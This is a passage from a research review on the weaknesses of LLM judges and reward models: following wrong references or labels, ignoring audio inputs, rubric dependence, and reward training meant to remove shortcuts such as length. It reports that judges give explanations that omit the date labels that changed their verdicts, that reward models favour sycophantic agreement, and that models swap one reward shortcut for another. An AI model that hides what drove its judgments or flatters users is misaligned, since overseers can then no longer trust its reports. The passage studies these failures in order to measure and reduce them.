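Overruling the reference is sometimes useful, because real answer keys contain mistakes, but it does harm when the judge's knowledge is out of date, for example if someone new has won a sports title since its training. Lee and colleagues conclude that judges in general are vulnerable and that larger models aren't reliably better, but the problem looks less severe in newer judges than this implies. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets, and the reasoning version of Qwen lost far less than the ordinary one.

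### Following a wrong value

Other judges have the opposite problem. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check the actions of AI agents, which are language models that operate other software. For example, an agent renting a car must pass the right vehicle ID to a booking function, and the judge decides whether the ID is correct.

In 257 test cases, researchers moved the correct value into a list of eight entries that an earlier step had returned. The judges received only the beginning of the list. The correct entry was near the top in one version and last, past the cutoff, in the other. One wrong entry was visible in both versions. The researchers measured AUROC, the probability that a correct value scores higher than a wrong one, which is 50% for guessing. Across the four judges tested, AUROC was 92–100% when the correct entry was visible and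 40–49% when it was hidden. When the hidden correct value was compared only with the visible wrong one, AUROC was 27–40%, so the judges usually scored the visible wrong value higher.

Ma and colleagues then had a separate model read the full history and write the value it expected, without seeing the agent's choice. With this note in the judge's input, AUROC rose to between 98% and 100%. The judges also gave higher scores to wrong values when the added text contained those values. In a set of 59 wrong values, three of the judges each accepted between 28 and 49 once their input included passages from the history that mentioned those values. The largest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted two.

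The two studies' results may differ because of what the judges learned in training. A language model may have learned the boiling point of water well, but it can't have learned a vehicle ID that a website generated a minute earlier, so it has little basis for rejecting the stated value. Nobody has tested this explanation on the same judges with both kinds of question.

### References and source documents

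A correct reference can also mislead a judge if the task has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues gave their judge four combinations of inputs and asked it to find false sentences in news summaries.

| Input besides the summary | Balanced accuracy | True sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 80% |
| The news article | 0.769 | 31% |
| A reference summary written by a person | 0.552 | 85% |
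| Both | 0.618 | 70% |

The reference summary didn't help the judge when given alone, and adding it to the article removed most of the article's benefit. A summary leaves out most of the article, so a true sentence may have no counterpart in the reference. The judge seems to have flagged such sentences as unsupported even when it could have found the facts in the article. On HaluEval's short questions, which have one right answer, the reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, while a passage containing the relevant facts raised it to 0.852.

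They also replaced the source documents with those of another item. In this experiment, chatbots had written answers from retrieved passages, and people had marked the errors in the answers. The judge found 61% of the errors with no passages, 76% with the wrong passages and 92% with the right ones. But the wrong passages also raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, while the right ones reduced them to 7.5. With the wrong passages, the judge made more complaints overall, and some of the extra ones happened to match real errors.

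### Grading a bar exam without the rules

An essay rubric sets how many points to deduct for each fault. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much judges depend on a rubric when grading answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Five people or AI systems each answered three questions, producing 15 essays. Three AI judges (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) and three human examiners graded the essays from 0 to 10.

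The AI judges' full input was the question, the official grading regulation, a model answer and the essay. The researchers then withheld either the regulation or the model answer. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if all graders give identical scores and 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Graders | Input | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three AI judges | Everything | 0.77 |
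| Three AI judges | No regulation | 0.57 |
| Three AI judges | No model answer | 0.47 |
| Three human examiners | Everything | 0.36 |

The AI judges agreed less when either document was removed, so both documents probably affected their scores. But the test used only 15 essays, and chance may account for some of the drop. The 95% interval for alpha with the full input runs from 0.54 to 0.91. The judges could also have ranked the essays in much the same order without the regulation but used different parts of the 0 to 10 scale, which would lower alpha.

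Judges can agree without being accurate. For example, three judges that graded essays by counting words would agree perfectly. The human examiners' low agreement comes mostly from three essays that reached the right conclusion but left out a decisive section of the law. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave scores between 6 and 8. The regulation doesn't specify how to treat this omission, so both ways of scoring are defensible. Without those three essays, agreement was 0.73 among the humans and 0.79 among the AI judges.

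Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 23 more models grade the essays. None of the 26 judges consistently shared the strict examiner's reading, and 22 gave the three disputed essays an average score of 5 or more. The judges agree with one another partly because they favor the same reading on a point that the rules leave open. A developer who chose judges for their agreement would not discover that the rules allow another reading.

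### Reversing the rubric

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained classifiers to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each rubric criterion alone. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for which doctors have written criteria, such as naming a suitable drug and the correct starting dose. The judge, a small model called Qwen2.5-7B, decided whether a response met each criterion. The classifiers predicted its verdicts with a balanced accuracy of 0.80 to 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses.

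Bagaria and colleagues regard this as a warning sign, but even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. For example, more responses fail a criterion that asks for an exact dose than one that asks for general advice, and the classifier may have learned which criteria are hard.

Their other two experiments test the judge directly. In one, a language model wrote two responses for each criterion, one meant to satisfy it and the other to violate it. The judge was right about both in 37.7% of 493 pairs and wrong about both in 17.8%. In the remaining pairs it gave both responses the same verdict. Flipping a coin for each response would, on average, get both right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in 25%.

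In the other experiment, the researchers kept the response and reversed the criterion. The judge's verdict changed as it should have in only 16.8% of cases with one model's responses and 32.2% with another's. Most often, the judge ruled that the response failed both the criterion and its opposite. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been faulty, although the researchers checked them by hand. The judge is also far weaker than models developers would choose today, so these figures are weak evidence about current judges.

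Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger judge, made better use of written requirements. When Kumar and colleagues gave it specific requirements for each answer, it made 3.59 fewer false complaints per error-free answer, though it didn't find more errors.

As with edited prompts, these tests need a control for wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured the effect of wording by comparing a judge's agreement with itself when a request is reworded and when the same request is repeated. Across 25 judges, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task with a rating scale and by at most 0.057 on the others.

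### Do music judges listen to the music?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ran four tests on judges that rate AI-generated music. Their main dataset, MusicEval, has 2,748 clips by 31 music generators. Experts rated each clip from 1 to 5 for musical quality and for alignment, meaning how well it matched the text prompt. Five openly available judges did the same.

The first test removed the audio and kept the prompt. The researchers used the experts' ratings of other generators' clips for the same prompt to calculate a floor for what the prompt alone can predict. The floor is a correlation of 0.08 for quality and 0.19 for alignment. Without audio, the judges' correlations with the experts were below the floor on both measures, at 0.01 to 0.05 for quality and 0.02 to 0.07 for alignment.

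With the audio, the correlations for quality rose to between 0.11 and 0.31. For comparison, the correlation between one expert's ratings and the average of the other experts' ratings is 0.61.

The second test played a different clip for the same prompt, made by another generator and almost equally long. To find out which clip the judge's score followed, they fitted this equation:

$$s = b_0 + b_1 e_{\text{played}} + b_2 e_{\text{replaced}}$$

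Here $s$ is the judge's score, $e_{\text{played}}$ is the experts' rating of the clip played to the judge, and $e_{\text{replaced}}$ is their rating of the clip that originally went with the item. All three are standardized. If the judge responds to the quality of the music, $b_1$ should be clearly larger than $b_2$. A judge that scored only the prompt would give the same score whichever clip was played, so its scores should not follow one rating more than the other.

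| Judge | Quality, with audio | Quality, no audio | Quality, clip played | Quality, clip replaced | Alignment, clip played |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Music Flamingo | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

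The first two columns of figures are correlations with the experts, and the last three are the coefficients from the swap. For alignment, all five judges followed the clip they were given, but for quality only Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen3-Omni clearly did. The differences for the other three were small enough to be due to chance.

Removing the audio lowered all five judges' correlation with the experts, but this shows only that having the audio made some difference, not that the judges used what was in it. Swapping the clip for another avoids giving the judges an unusual input with no audio, and can also show whether a better clip gets a better score.

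Even Qwen3-Omni, the strongest judge, didn't measure quality separately from alignment. When the researchers used both expert ratings to predict its quality score, the alignment rating had a coefficient of 0.37 and the quality rating only 0.07. When they paired clips with the wrong prompts, its alignment scores fell by 1.57 points, as they should, but its quality scores also fell by 1.05 points, although the music was the same. The four smaller judges lowered their alignment scores by at most 0.46 points in this test.

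### Two clips at once, and other wordings

In the third test, each judge chose the better of two clips played one after the other, then chose again with the order reversed. A judge that picks the same position both times has chosen a different clip each time. The four smaller judges did this in 69% to 99% of 600 pairs, and Qwen3-Omni did it in 25% of pairs. Music Flamingo nearly always picked the second clip.

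The order of the clips affected the smaller judges about as much when the experts thought one clip was far better as when they thought the two were close. Some of these judges did better when they rated one clip at a time. Audio Flamingo 3's ability to use the audio depended on how the experimenters asked. It ranked the clips as the experts did 66% of the time when it rated them separately, but only 50% of the time, the same as guessing, when it compared them directly.

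In the fourth test, they reworded the instructions but kept the meaning the same. On all the clips, Music Flamingo's correlation with the experts for quality ranged from 0.00 to 0.25 across three wordings, and Qwen3-Omni's ranged from 0.13 to 0.31. Qwen3-Omni's range is about as wide as the gap between the best and worst judges in the table, so a ranking based on one wording could easily change with another. For alignment, Qwen3-Omni's correlation hardly changed.

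The results cover only judges that fit on one workstation, so larger commercial models may do better. In the main dataset, experts also tended to give the same clips high marks for both quality and alignment, which makes the two hard to separate.

### Wrong labels in speech judging

AI judges of speech often receive text along with the recording, such as a label from an emotion-recognition program. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wrong labels in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*. They used 240 recordings of actors speaking two neutral sentences in eight emotional tones. The judge had to name the emotion, either from the recording alone or from the recording and a written description with a wrong label. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

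| Judge | Recording only | Recording and wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 47% | 10% |
| GPT-Audio | 29% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 35% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 13% | 5% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 38% |
| Voxtral-Small | 17% | 0% |

GPT-Audio and Qwen3-Omni-Instruct could recognize some emotions from the audio alone, but they got every answer wrong when the false label was included. Relying on the label can be reasonable, because the emotion program is right about 80% of the time, more often than any of the judges, so a judge that follows it will usually be more accurate. But a developer who wants a second opinion on the recording won't get one from a judge that repeats the program's label.

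When the task was to name the language being spoken, four of the six judges were right nearly every time despite a wrong label. Park and colleagues conclude that judges reject a label if they can check it by listening. However, the judges may have checked it by reading, because the written description included a transcript and five of the six could identify the language from the text alone at least 96% of the time.

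A second experiment is more convincing because it paired the recording with a wrong reference label instead of the full description. Gemini-3-Flash never repeated the wrong language label, but it repeated the wrong emotion label in 58% to 85% of cases, depending on where the label appeared in the instructions. Position had a larger effect on GPT-Audio, which repeated the wrong emotion label 45% of the time when it came after the question and 99% when it appeared as a hint in the rubric.

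A judge may not check a label even when it can. Audio Flamingo 3 identified languages almost perfectly from the recordings alone, but it repeated a wrong language label 89% of the time when the label was in the rubric, compared with 7% when the label came before the question.

### Do the judge's reasons mention what changed its verdict?

Many AI judges explain their verdicts. To test whether these explanations reveal which inputs affected the verdict, two studies added a false statement about each response and checked whether the judge mentioned it.

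Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added a label for each response, saying for example that it dated from 1950 or 2025, or that a human expert had written it. They then swapped the two labels and changed nothing else. GPT-4o chose the first answer to the factual questions 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% of the time when it was labelled 1950. Gemini-2.5-Flash chose it 58% and 42% of the time. None of the judges' explanations mentioned the labels; they cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

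*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The date often had a large effect. Swapping the dates on the stories changed how often Claude-3-Haiku chose the first story by 71 percentage points, and the model never mentioned the dates in its explanations.

Two judges, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B, mentioned the dates more often, in 46% and 57% of their explanations on the factual questions. But swapping the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On the stories, Gemma never mentioned the dates and Qwen did so in 5% of its explanations, yet both judges' choices still shifted by about 30 points.

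The smaller effects in both studies are uncertain. With 100 pairs, a 4-point shift is a net change of only four verdicts. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so the measure may understate how many verdicts changed. But the large shifts are hard to dismiss, and they show that an explanation can leave out something that affected the verdict.

The response format may have contributed to the silence. The judges had to choose before giving a short reason, so the reason played no part in the choice. A judge that reasons at length before deciding might mention more. But writing something first can also change the ratings. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski asked their music judges to state the probability that a clip matched its prompt before rating it, the ratings of three of the four smaller judges followed the stated probability more closely than their ordinary ratings did, but their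 agreement with the experts didn't improve.

Adding a label tests something different from removing an input. A good judge's verdict shouldn't change when only the date on a response changes, but it should sometimes change when the question is missing or wrong. A judge could use every question and still prefer anything dated 2025, or it could ignore both the labels and the question. Sensitivity to an added label also doesn't show that the judge uses such information in ordinary work, where responses seldom come with a date or a description of the author.

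The inserted labels do show why a developer shouldn't rely on a judge's explanation of how it used the question. A judge may write that a response "fully addresses the user's request", but it could write that about any fluent response. A developer can test the claim directly by swapping in a similar question that the response doesn't answer, since a judge that uses the question should then stop making the claim.

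## Does training against prompt-independent reward help?

If a reward model's response-only preferences are mostly shortcuts, training it to rely on them less should improve its results on new data. Several groups have tried this since 2024 and report gains, but it is hard to tell whether removing shortcuts caused them, because every method also changes the training in some other way.

### Responses borrowed from other prompts

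RRM (robust reward model) is the earliest of the methods compared here. Liu and colleagues start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. In their graph, the prompt and the two responses together determine a contextual signal, which measures how much better one response serves the prompt. The responses alone determine an artifact, such as length, formatting or a stock phrase. The signal should affect the preference label, but the artifact may affect it too, and ordinary preference data can't always show whether it does. For example, if the response that serves the prompt better is always longer, a model that rewards length fits the labels perfectly.

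Their remedy is to add pairs that include responses to other prompts. They shuffle the dataset twice, so that each example gets two random partners and its prompt gets four borrowed responses. Two rules supply the labels:

- Either of the prompt's own responses beats any borrowed one, which gives eight new pairs.
- Any two borrowed responses tie, which gives six more.

In the first kind of pair, each response wins four times under its own prompt and loses four times under other prompts, so no feature of the response alone can predict the winner.

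Many of the new pairs are too easy to teach a reward model much, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept the pairs where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. Adding these to the original 700,000 pairs made 2.4 million training examples.

Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. The researchers also used each reward model to choose training data for a language model, then tested the language model on AlpacaEval 2, which compares its responses with GPT-4's. The win rate, adjusted for response length, rose from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the average response shrank from 2,416 to 1,723 characters.

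In another experiment, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the preferred responses before training. In best-of-n selection, the RRM then picked responses with the phrase less often than an ordinary reward model did. This is the clearest evidence that the method weakens a shortcut, because the phrase doesn't make a response better.

Liu and colleagues also argue that the extra pairs remove the artifact's effect on the label. This claim is too strong because the original pairs stay in the training set with their original labels. A reward model could check whether each response is on topic and, if both are, prefer the longer one. It would get all the borrowed-response pairs right and still use length in best-of-n, where the candidates are usually all on topic. The shorter responses suggest that the real model relied on length less than this hypothetical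 one.

### Splitting the reward gap

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate how much of a reward model's preference doesn't depend on the prompt. They first replaced the prompts in two datasets that an existing reward model had been trained on. The gaps between its scores for chosen and rejected responses stayed centered on their original values. Because the model had trained on these pairs, it may have partly memorized which responses won.

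They split the reward into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part:

$$r(x, y) = r_1(x, y) + r_2(y)$$

The method uses the gap between the scores of two responses, $\Delta r(x) = \Delta r_1(x) + \Delta r_2$, which cancels any offset $c(x)$.

To find $r_2$, Mao and colleagues average preference probabilities over many prompts instead of averaging scores, because large score differences under a few prompts can dominate an average score. Suppose response A beats response B by a million points under one prompt in a thousand and loses by one point under the rest. The average score strongly favors A, although B is better under 99.9% of prompts.

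Their formal conditions use mutual information, which measures how much one random quantity reveals about another. The preference from $r_1$ should reveal nothing about the model's average preference across prompts, and the preference from $r_2$ should contain nothing beyond that average. A useless split in which $r_1$ always prefers the same side would also meet these conditions, so they require the preference from $r_1$ to be as uncertain as possible across the dataset. They prove that the following choice of $\Delta r_2$ for each pair is optimal:

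$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta r_2)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Once the prompt-free gap has been subtracted, the remainder favors each response equally on average across prompts. The left side falls steadily as $\Delta r_2$ rises, so a binary search finds its value. The search needs only the scores that the reward model in training gives the two responses under several prompts, so it doesn't require training a second model.

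Suppose the chosen response scores 3 points above the rejected one under its own prompt and 1 point above it under another, and both prompts count equally. The prompt-free gap is then 2. Subtracting it leaves gaps of 1 and −1, and the corresponding probabilities of preferring the chosen response average one half.

In principle, the average should give more weight to prompts that could plausibly have led to both responses. A developer who has the language model that wrote the responses can use it to calculate how likely each prompt is to have led to them. Otherwise, Mao and colleagues give the real prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among random prompts. In the example, a weight of 0.9 on the real prompt raises the prompt-free gap from 2 to about 2.84, and a weight of 1 raises it to 3, the whole gap. Mao and colleagues defend a weight of 1 as a pessimistic estimate, but it counts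 even the part of the gap that depends on the prompt as prompt-free.

### Changing the order of the examples

Mao and colleagues don't subtract the prompt-free part from the reward. They use it to decide which pairs to train on next:

1. Draw pairs from the dataset and calculate each one's prompt-free gap, chosen minus rejected.
2. Put pairs with a gap below a threshold into the next training batch.
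3. Return the others to the dataset for later, up to a limited number of times.
4. Update the reward model with the usual Bradley-Terry loss, then adjust the threshold to follow the boundary between small and large gaps in recent batches.

If a model has started to favor long responses, the gap tends to be large and positive in pairs won by the longer response, and small or negative in pairs won by the shorter one. Training first on the pairs won by the shorter response weakens the preference for length.

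The experiment used two artificial datasets made from SHP, a public preference dataset, and a reward model with one billion parameters. In the first dataset, the longer response won 80% of the pairs. Reordering raised average RewardBench accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. That improvement is much larger than the variation between training runs, but guessing would score 50%, so neither model performed well.

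For the second dataset, they copied half of the SHP pairs, added an instruction to each copied prompt and reversed the label. If the longer response had originally won, the new instruction was "Give a response that is as short as possible." A reward model can learn to get both versions right only if it uses the prompt. The model trained the ordinary way scored 46.4%, and the prompt-free part of its reward came to favor responses that people had originally rejected. The model trained with reordering scored 51.6%, close to the 52.0% from training on the original pairs alone.

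### Guessing the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues try to strengthen the prompt's influence directly. They reason that if a response does what the user wanted, it should be possible to infer the user's intention from it. In their causal graph, the response depends on both the hidden intention behind the prompt and a separate set of artifacts.

They first train a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the prompt from the response. A language model reads the response, and a second network, a sparse autoencoder, describes the model's internal state with a small number of active features. A linear formula then predicts the prompt's representation from the 192 strongest features. The training data have 20,000 prompts with four responses each, three of them from much larger language models. The four responses differ in style but answer the same request, so the decoder should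 learn to ignore style.

The prediction error, $s$, is low when the response gives a good idea of its prompt. Lu and colleagues add the difference between the two errors to the usual loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k(s_c - s_r)\big)$$

If the chosen response reveals more about the prompt, $s_c - s_r$ is negative. If the added term is −1, for example, the reward model needs a score gap of 2 to reach the loss it would normally reach with a gap of 1, so training pushes harder on that pair. If the rejected response reveals more, training pushes less. The finished reward model doesn't use the decoder.

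For the larger reward model, with nine billion parameters, RewardBench accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In best-of-8 selection, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose only slightly, from 48.3% to 49.9%. The improvement was clearer in a test with rewritten responses. When one long version of a response stayed on topic and another drifted slightly, the ordinary reward model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, and the new one did so 64.2% of the time.

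### The same method in different hands

Both later studies also ran RRM for comparison. The table shows the percentage-point change in RewardBench accuracy relative to ordinary training in the same study.

| Method | Base model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM, original | Gemma-2-9B | −1.3 | +14.0 | +5.4 | −4.0 | +3.5 |
| RRM, repeated | Llama-3-8B | +2 | +6 | +8 | +4 | +5 |
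| RRM, repeated | Gemma-2-9B | +0.8 | +4.6 | −8.8 | +8.5 | +1.3 |
| Reordering | Llama-3-8B | +3 | +9 | +14 | +11 | +10 |
| Prompt prediction | Gemma-2-9B | −1.7 | +5.5 | −1.5 | +7.0 | +2.3 |

The average here weights the four categories equally, whereas Lu and colleagues' headline gain of 3.6 points weights every pair equally, so reasoning counts for more.

RRM's effects on safety and reasoning are positive in some studies and negative in others. Liu and colleagues found a loss on reasoning, which they attributed to the nature of mathematics and coding, where they expected artifacts to matter less. Both repetitions found a gain on reasoning. The repetitions differ from the original study in other ways besides the base model. Lu and colleagues, for example, used 70,000 original pairs and had to adapt the ties to a different kind of reward model.

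Chat Hard was the only category that improved every time. Many of its pairs come from the test by Zeng and colleagues, which pairs a plain but correct response with a more polished one that misses the request. A reward model that relies more on the prompt should improve most on such pairs, so this result fits the prediction. However, some of the polished responses answer a different but similar prompt, so those pairs resemble the extra pairs that RRM trains on.

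### An answer that is bad under any prompt

Suppose a user asks how to get a wine stain out of a cotton shirt, and the rejected response recommends soaking the shirt in a mixture of bleach and ammonia, which gives off toxic gas. This is bad advice for almost any prompt.

RRM's rules treat a rejected response as still acceptable for its own prompt. Under that prompt, the bleach answer is therefore labeled better than any response borrowed from another prompt. When it and a harmless response both appear under an unrelated prompt, the pair is labeled a tie. A garbled answer would be labeled the same way. Only the original pair, which stays in the data, still trains the model to treat the advice as bad.

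Mao and colleagues treat a large prompt-free gap as prejudice, so their ideal reward model would not penalize the bleach answer when the prompt is hidden. Their method does less harm than this implies, because it postpones the pair only after the gap has grown. A reward model that hasn't yet learned to reject the answer has a small gap on that pair and trains on it as usual.

The prompt predictor has a different problem. The bleach answer is full of words about stains and shirts, so its prompt is easy to guess, but a refusal to explain how to make toxic gas may reveal less about the request than an answer that complies. To account for this, Lu and colleagues switch off the extra term when the chosen response has a much higher error than the rejected one, which happens in about 7% of pairs. Safety accuracy still fell, from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for a smaller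 one.

Another approach doesn't assume that response-only quality is spurious. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) divides a reward model's internal representation of the prompt and response into two parts. Only the first part determines the reward. Training discourages the second from containing anything that predicts preferences, while a decoder has to rebuild the original representation from both parts, which discourages the model from discarding information. The first part can still represent the danger of the bleach answer. But if longer responses are usually preferred, length also predicts preferences, so training favors keeping it in the first part too. The researchers report that their models were nevertheless less sensitive to length and flattery.

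### When one bias replaces another

When developers remove one shortcut from a reward, training still pushes the language model to find others. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call this bias substitution in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). They trained a three-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty from its reward for every 100 tokens it wrote. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only that test would have missed the drop.

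Models trained without the penalty kept their original confidence and accuracy, and each setting had four training runs, so the penalty very probably caused the change. It is less certain that the model substituted confidence for length. Shorter responses may simply have left out expressions of doubt, and they may have given the model less room to work out an answer.

The methods above target many response-only features at once, so a language model might instead exploit features that involve both the prompt and the response. Lu and colleagues' method looks the most vulnerable to this. A response that begins by repeating the request makes its prompt easy to guess, so a language model trained on their reward could learn to begin every response that way. Their best-of-8 test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the candidates come from a model that wasn't trained on this reward.

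Lamparth and colleagues also prove that benchmark scores can't rule out bias substitution. They construct four cases with the same original reward, correction and benchmark data. Only the language model at the start of training differs. The corrected reward gets the same benchmark scores in all four cases, but training produces different outcomes: a clean improvement, an improvement with a new bias, a substitution that doesn't improve true quality, and an overcorrection that lowers it. The proof holds even for a benchmark that includes the true quality of every response, because a trained language model writes responses that differ from those in the benchmark. The proof shows that such failures are possible but doesn't show that they are common. The researchers recommend measuring both quality and other biases, such as overconfidence, on responses selected or written under the corrected reward.

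The correlation between score and length across all responses can be small even when a reward model has a length bias among responses to the same prompt. Lamparth and colleagues applied *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which subtracts a length penalty from existing scores, to five reward models. The average size of the correlation across all AlpacaEval responses fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the five models now tended to score shorter responses higher, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one.

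None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reports enough evidence to establish a clean success. For RRM, they note that Liu and colleagues tested language models trained from only one starting model, gave no measure of uncertainty and tracked no feature except length.

Correcting for features such as length can also remove useful information. In 2025 experiments described by Lamparth and colleagues, Bu and colleagues balanced preference data so that longer responses no longer won more often. After reinforcement learning on the new reward, the language model's average response fell from 198 tokens to 125. An AI judge preferred its responses in 25% of comparisons and the alternative in 45%. A second method let the value of length depend on the prompt. That model won 37% of comparisons with an ordinarily trained one and lost 28%, while writing somewhat shorter responses. These are single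 training runs, but they suggest that length was a legitimate sign of quality for some prompts. When the judge of emotion descriptions learned to ignore length and win rates, its accuracy on EmoPrefer fell almost to chance.

### Fewer shortcuts or better training data?

The gains show that some response-only preferences were harmful, but not that the whole response-only part of the reward was spurious. The best evidence comes from ODIN, an earlier method that separates only length from the rest of the reward, which Liu and colleagues also tested. ODIN raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 48.3%, nearly four-fifths of RRM's gain, and did slightly better than RRM on MT-Bench. Most of RRM's benefit in chat may therefore come from correcting the well-known length bias.

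RRM also trained on more than three times as many examples as the ordinary model, and Liu and colleagues didn't try adding the same number of pairs of another kind. Dropping the ties, which train the model to be indifferent between two off-topic responses, lowered the adjusted win rate by less than a point and slightly raised the MT-Bench score. The extra pairs may have helped simply by training the model to recognize the topic, which any more varied training set might also have done.

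Mao and colleagues' method adds no pairs, so extra data can't explain its gains. It also beat RRM on both base models they tried. But it may work by focusing on difficult examples. They say it favored the original pairs in the second artificial dataset because these were harder to learn than the reversed copies. They describe a simpler method that trains more on pairs with a small total gap, without splitting the gap into parts, but they don't compare it with their own. If the simpler method did as well, the split would be unnecessary.

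Lu and colleagues add no preference pairs either, but they trained their decoder on text written by much larger models. On 300 test pairs, the decoder's error was lower for the preferred response only 48.7% of the time. They think this suggests that the decoder contributes something other than human preferences. It also means that the score doesn't directly indicate which response is better, so it is unclear why it improves accuracy. They report results for the best-performing value of $k$, so the gain may be smaller on a new benchmark.

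Two control experiments would separate these explanations. One would give an ordinary reward model as many extra pairs as RRM receives, without mixing prompts. The other would reorder examples by their total gap. A third would compare each reward model's response-only accuracy, before and after the correction, with the floor set by human ratings. If the corrected model fell below the floor, it might have lost some of its ability to recognize answers that are bad under any prompt, like the one about bleach.

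## Can an oversight signal pass these tests and still be wrong?

A prompt swap shows whether a score depends on the prompt, but not whether it does so for a good reason. A reward model that favors responses agreeing with the user must rely on the prompt for the user's views, so its scores will change when the prompt does.

### Agreeing with the user

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give the example of a user who believes 0.11 is larger than 0.9. One response corrects the user, and the other says the user is absolutely right. A judge with a sycophancy bias, a tendency to favor agreement or flattery regardless of the facts, picks the second.

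Suppose the two responses are "0.11 is larger" and "0.9 is larger". A judge that always sides with the user will prefer whichever response matches the user's belief. Its verdict depends entirely on the prompt, but it never compares the numbers. If users hold the two beliefs equally often, a response-only baseline can't predict its verdicts, just as no partial-input baseline could detect the code words that Feng and colleagues split between premise and hypothesis.

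In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in five reward models, using questions from four tests of knowledge and reasoning. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message.

| Reward model | Sides with the user's wrong answer | Sides with the user's correct answer |
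|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (OpenAssistant) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama, 8 billion | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork V2, Llama, 8 billion | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 24% | 96% |

An ideal model would score 0% in the first column and 100% in the second. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, often went wrong even after a correct suggestion. Any suggestion seems to disrupt it, so the 63% isn't purely a preference for agreement. The AllenAI model is a clearer case of preferring agreement, because it almost never went wrong when the user was right.

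The larger Qwen-based Skywork model did best here. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's random swaps, it also gave 99% of responses their highest score under their own prompt. But for almost a quarter of the questions it otherwise ranked correctly, it still favored the answer that agreed with the user's mistake.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, tested longer responses. For each factual question on which the user held a false belief, a language model wrote 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing responses the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?"

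Both experiments suggest that changing only the user's opinion, while keeping the question the same, is a better test than a random swap. The correct answer stays the same, so a good grader's ranking should too.

Sycophancy is hard to remove because agreeing with the user is often right. Fein and colleagues tried to remove it by finding the direction in the reward models' internal states most associated with agreeing with the user, then subtracting it. When this reduced agreement with wrong answers, it also reduced agreement with correct ones or caused other problems. The same technique worked much better for biases about length and expressions of doubt.

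Human preference data contain the same mixture. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable of two responses than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the difference came from cases where the user was right, but for invalid claims about moral or personal matters it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

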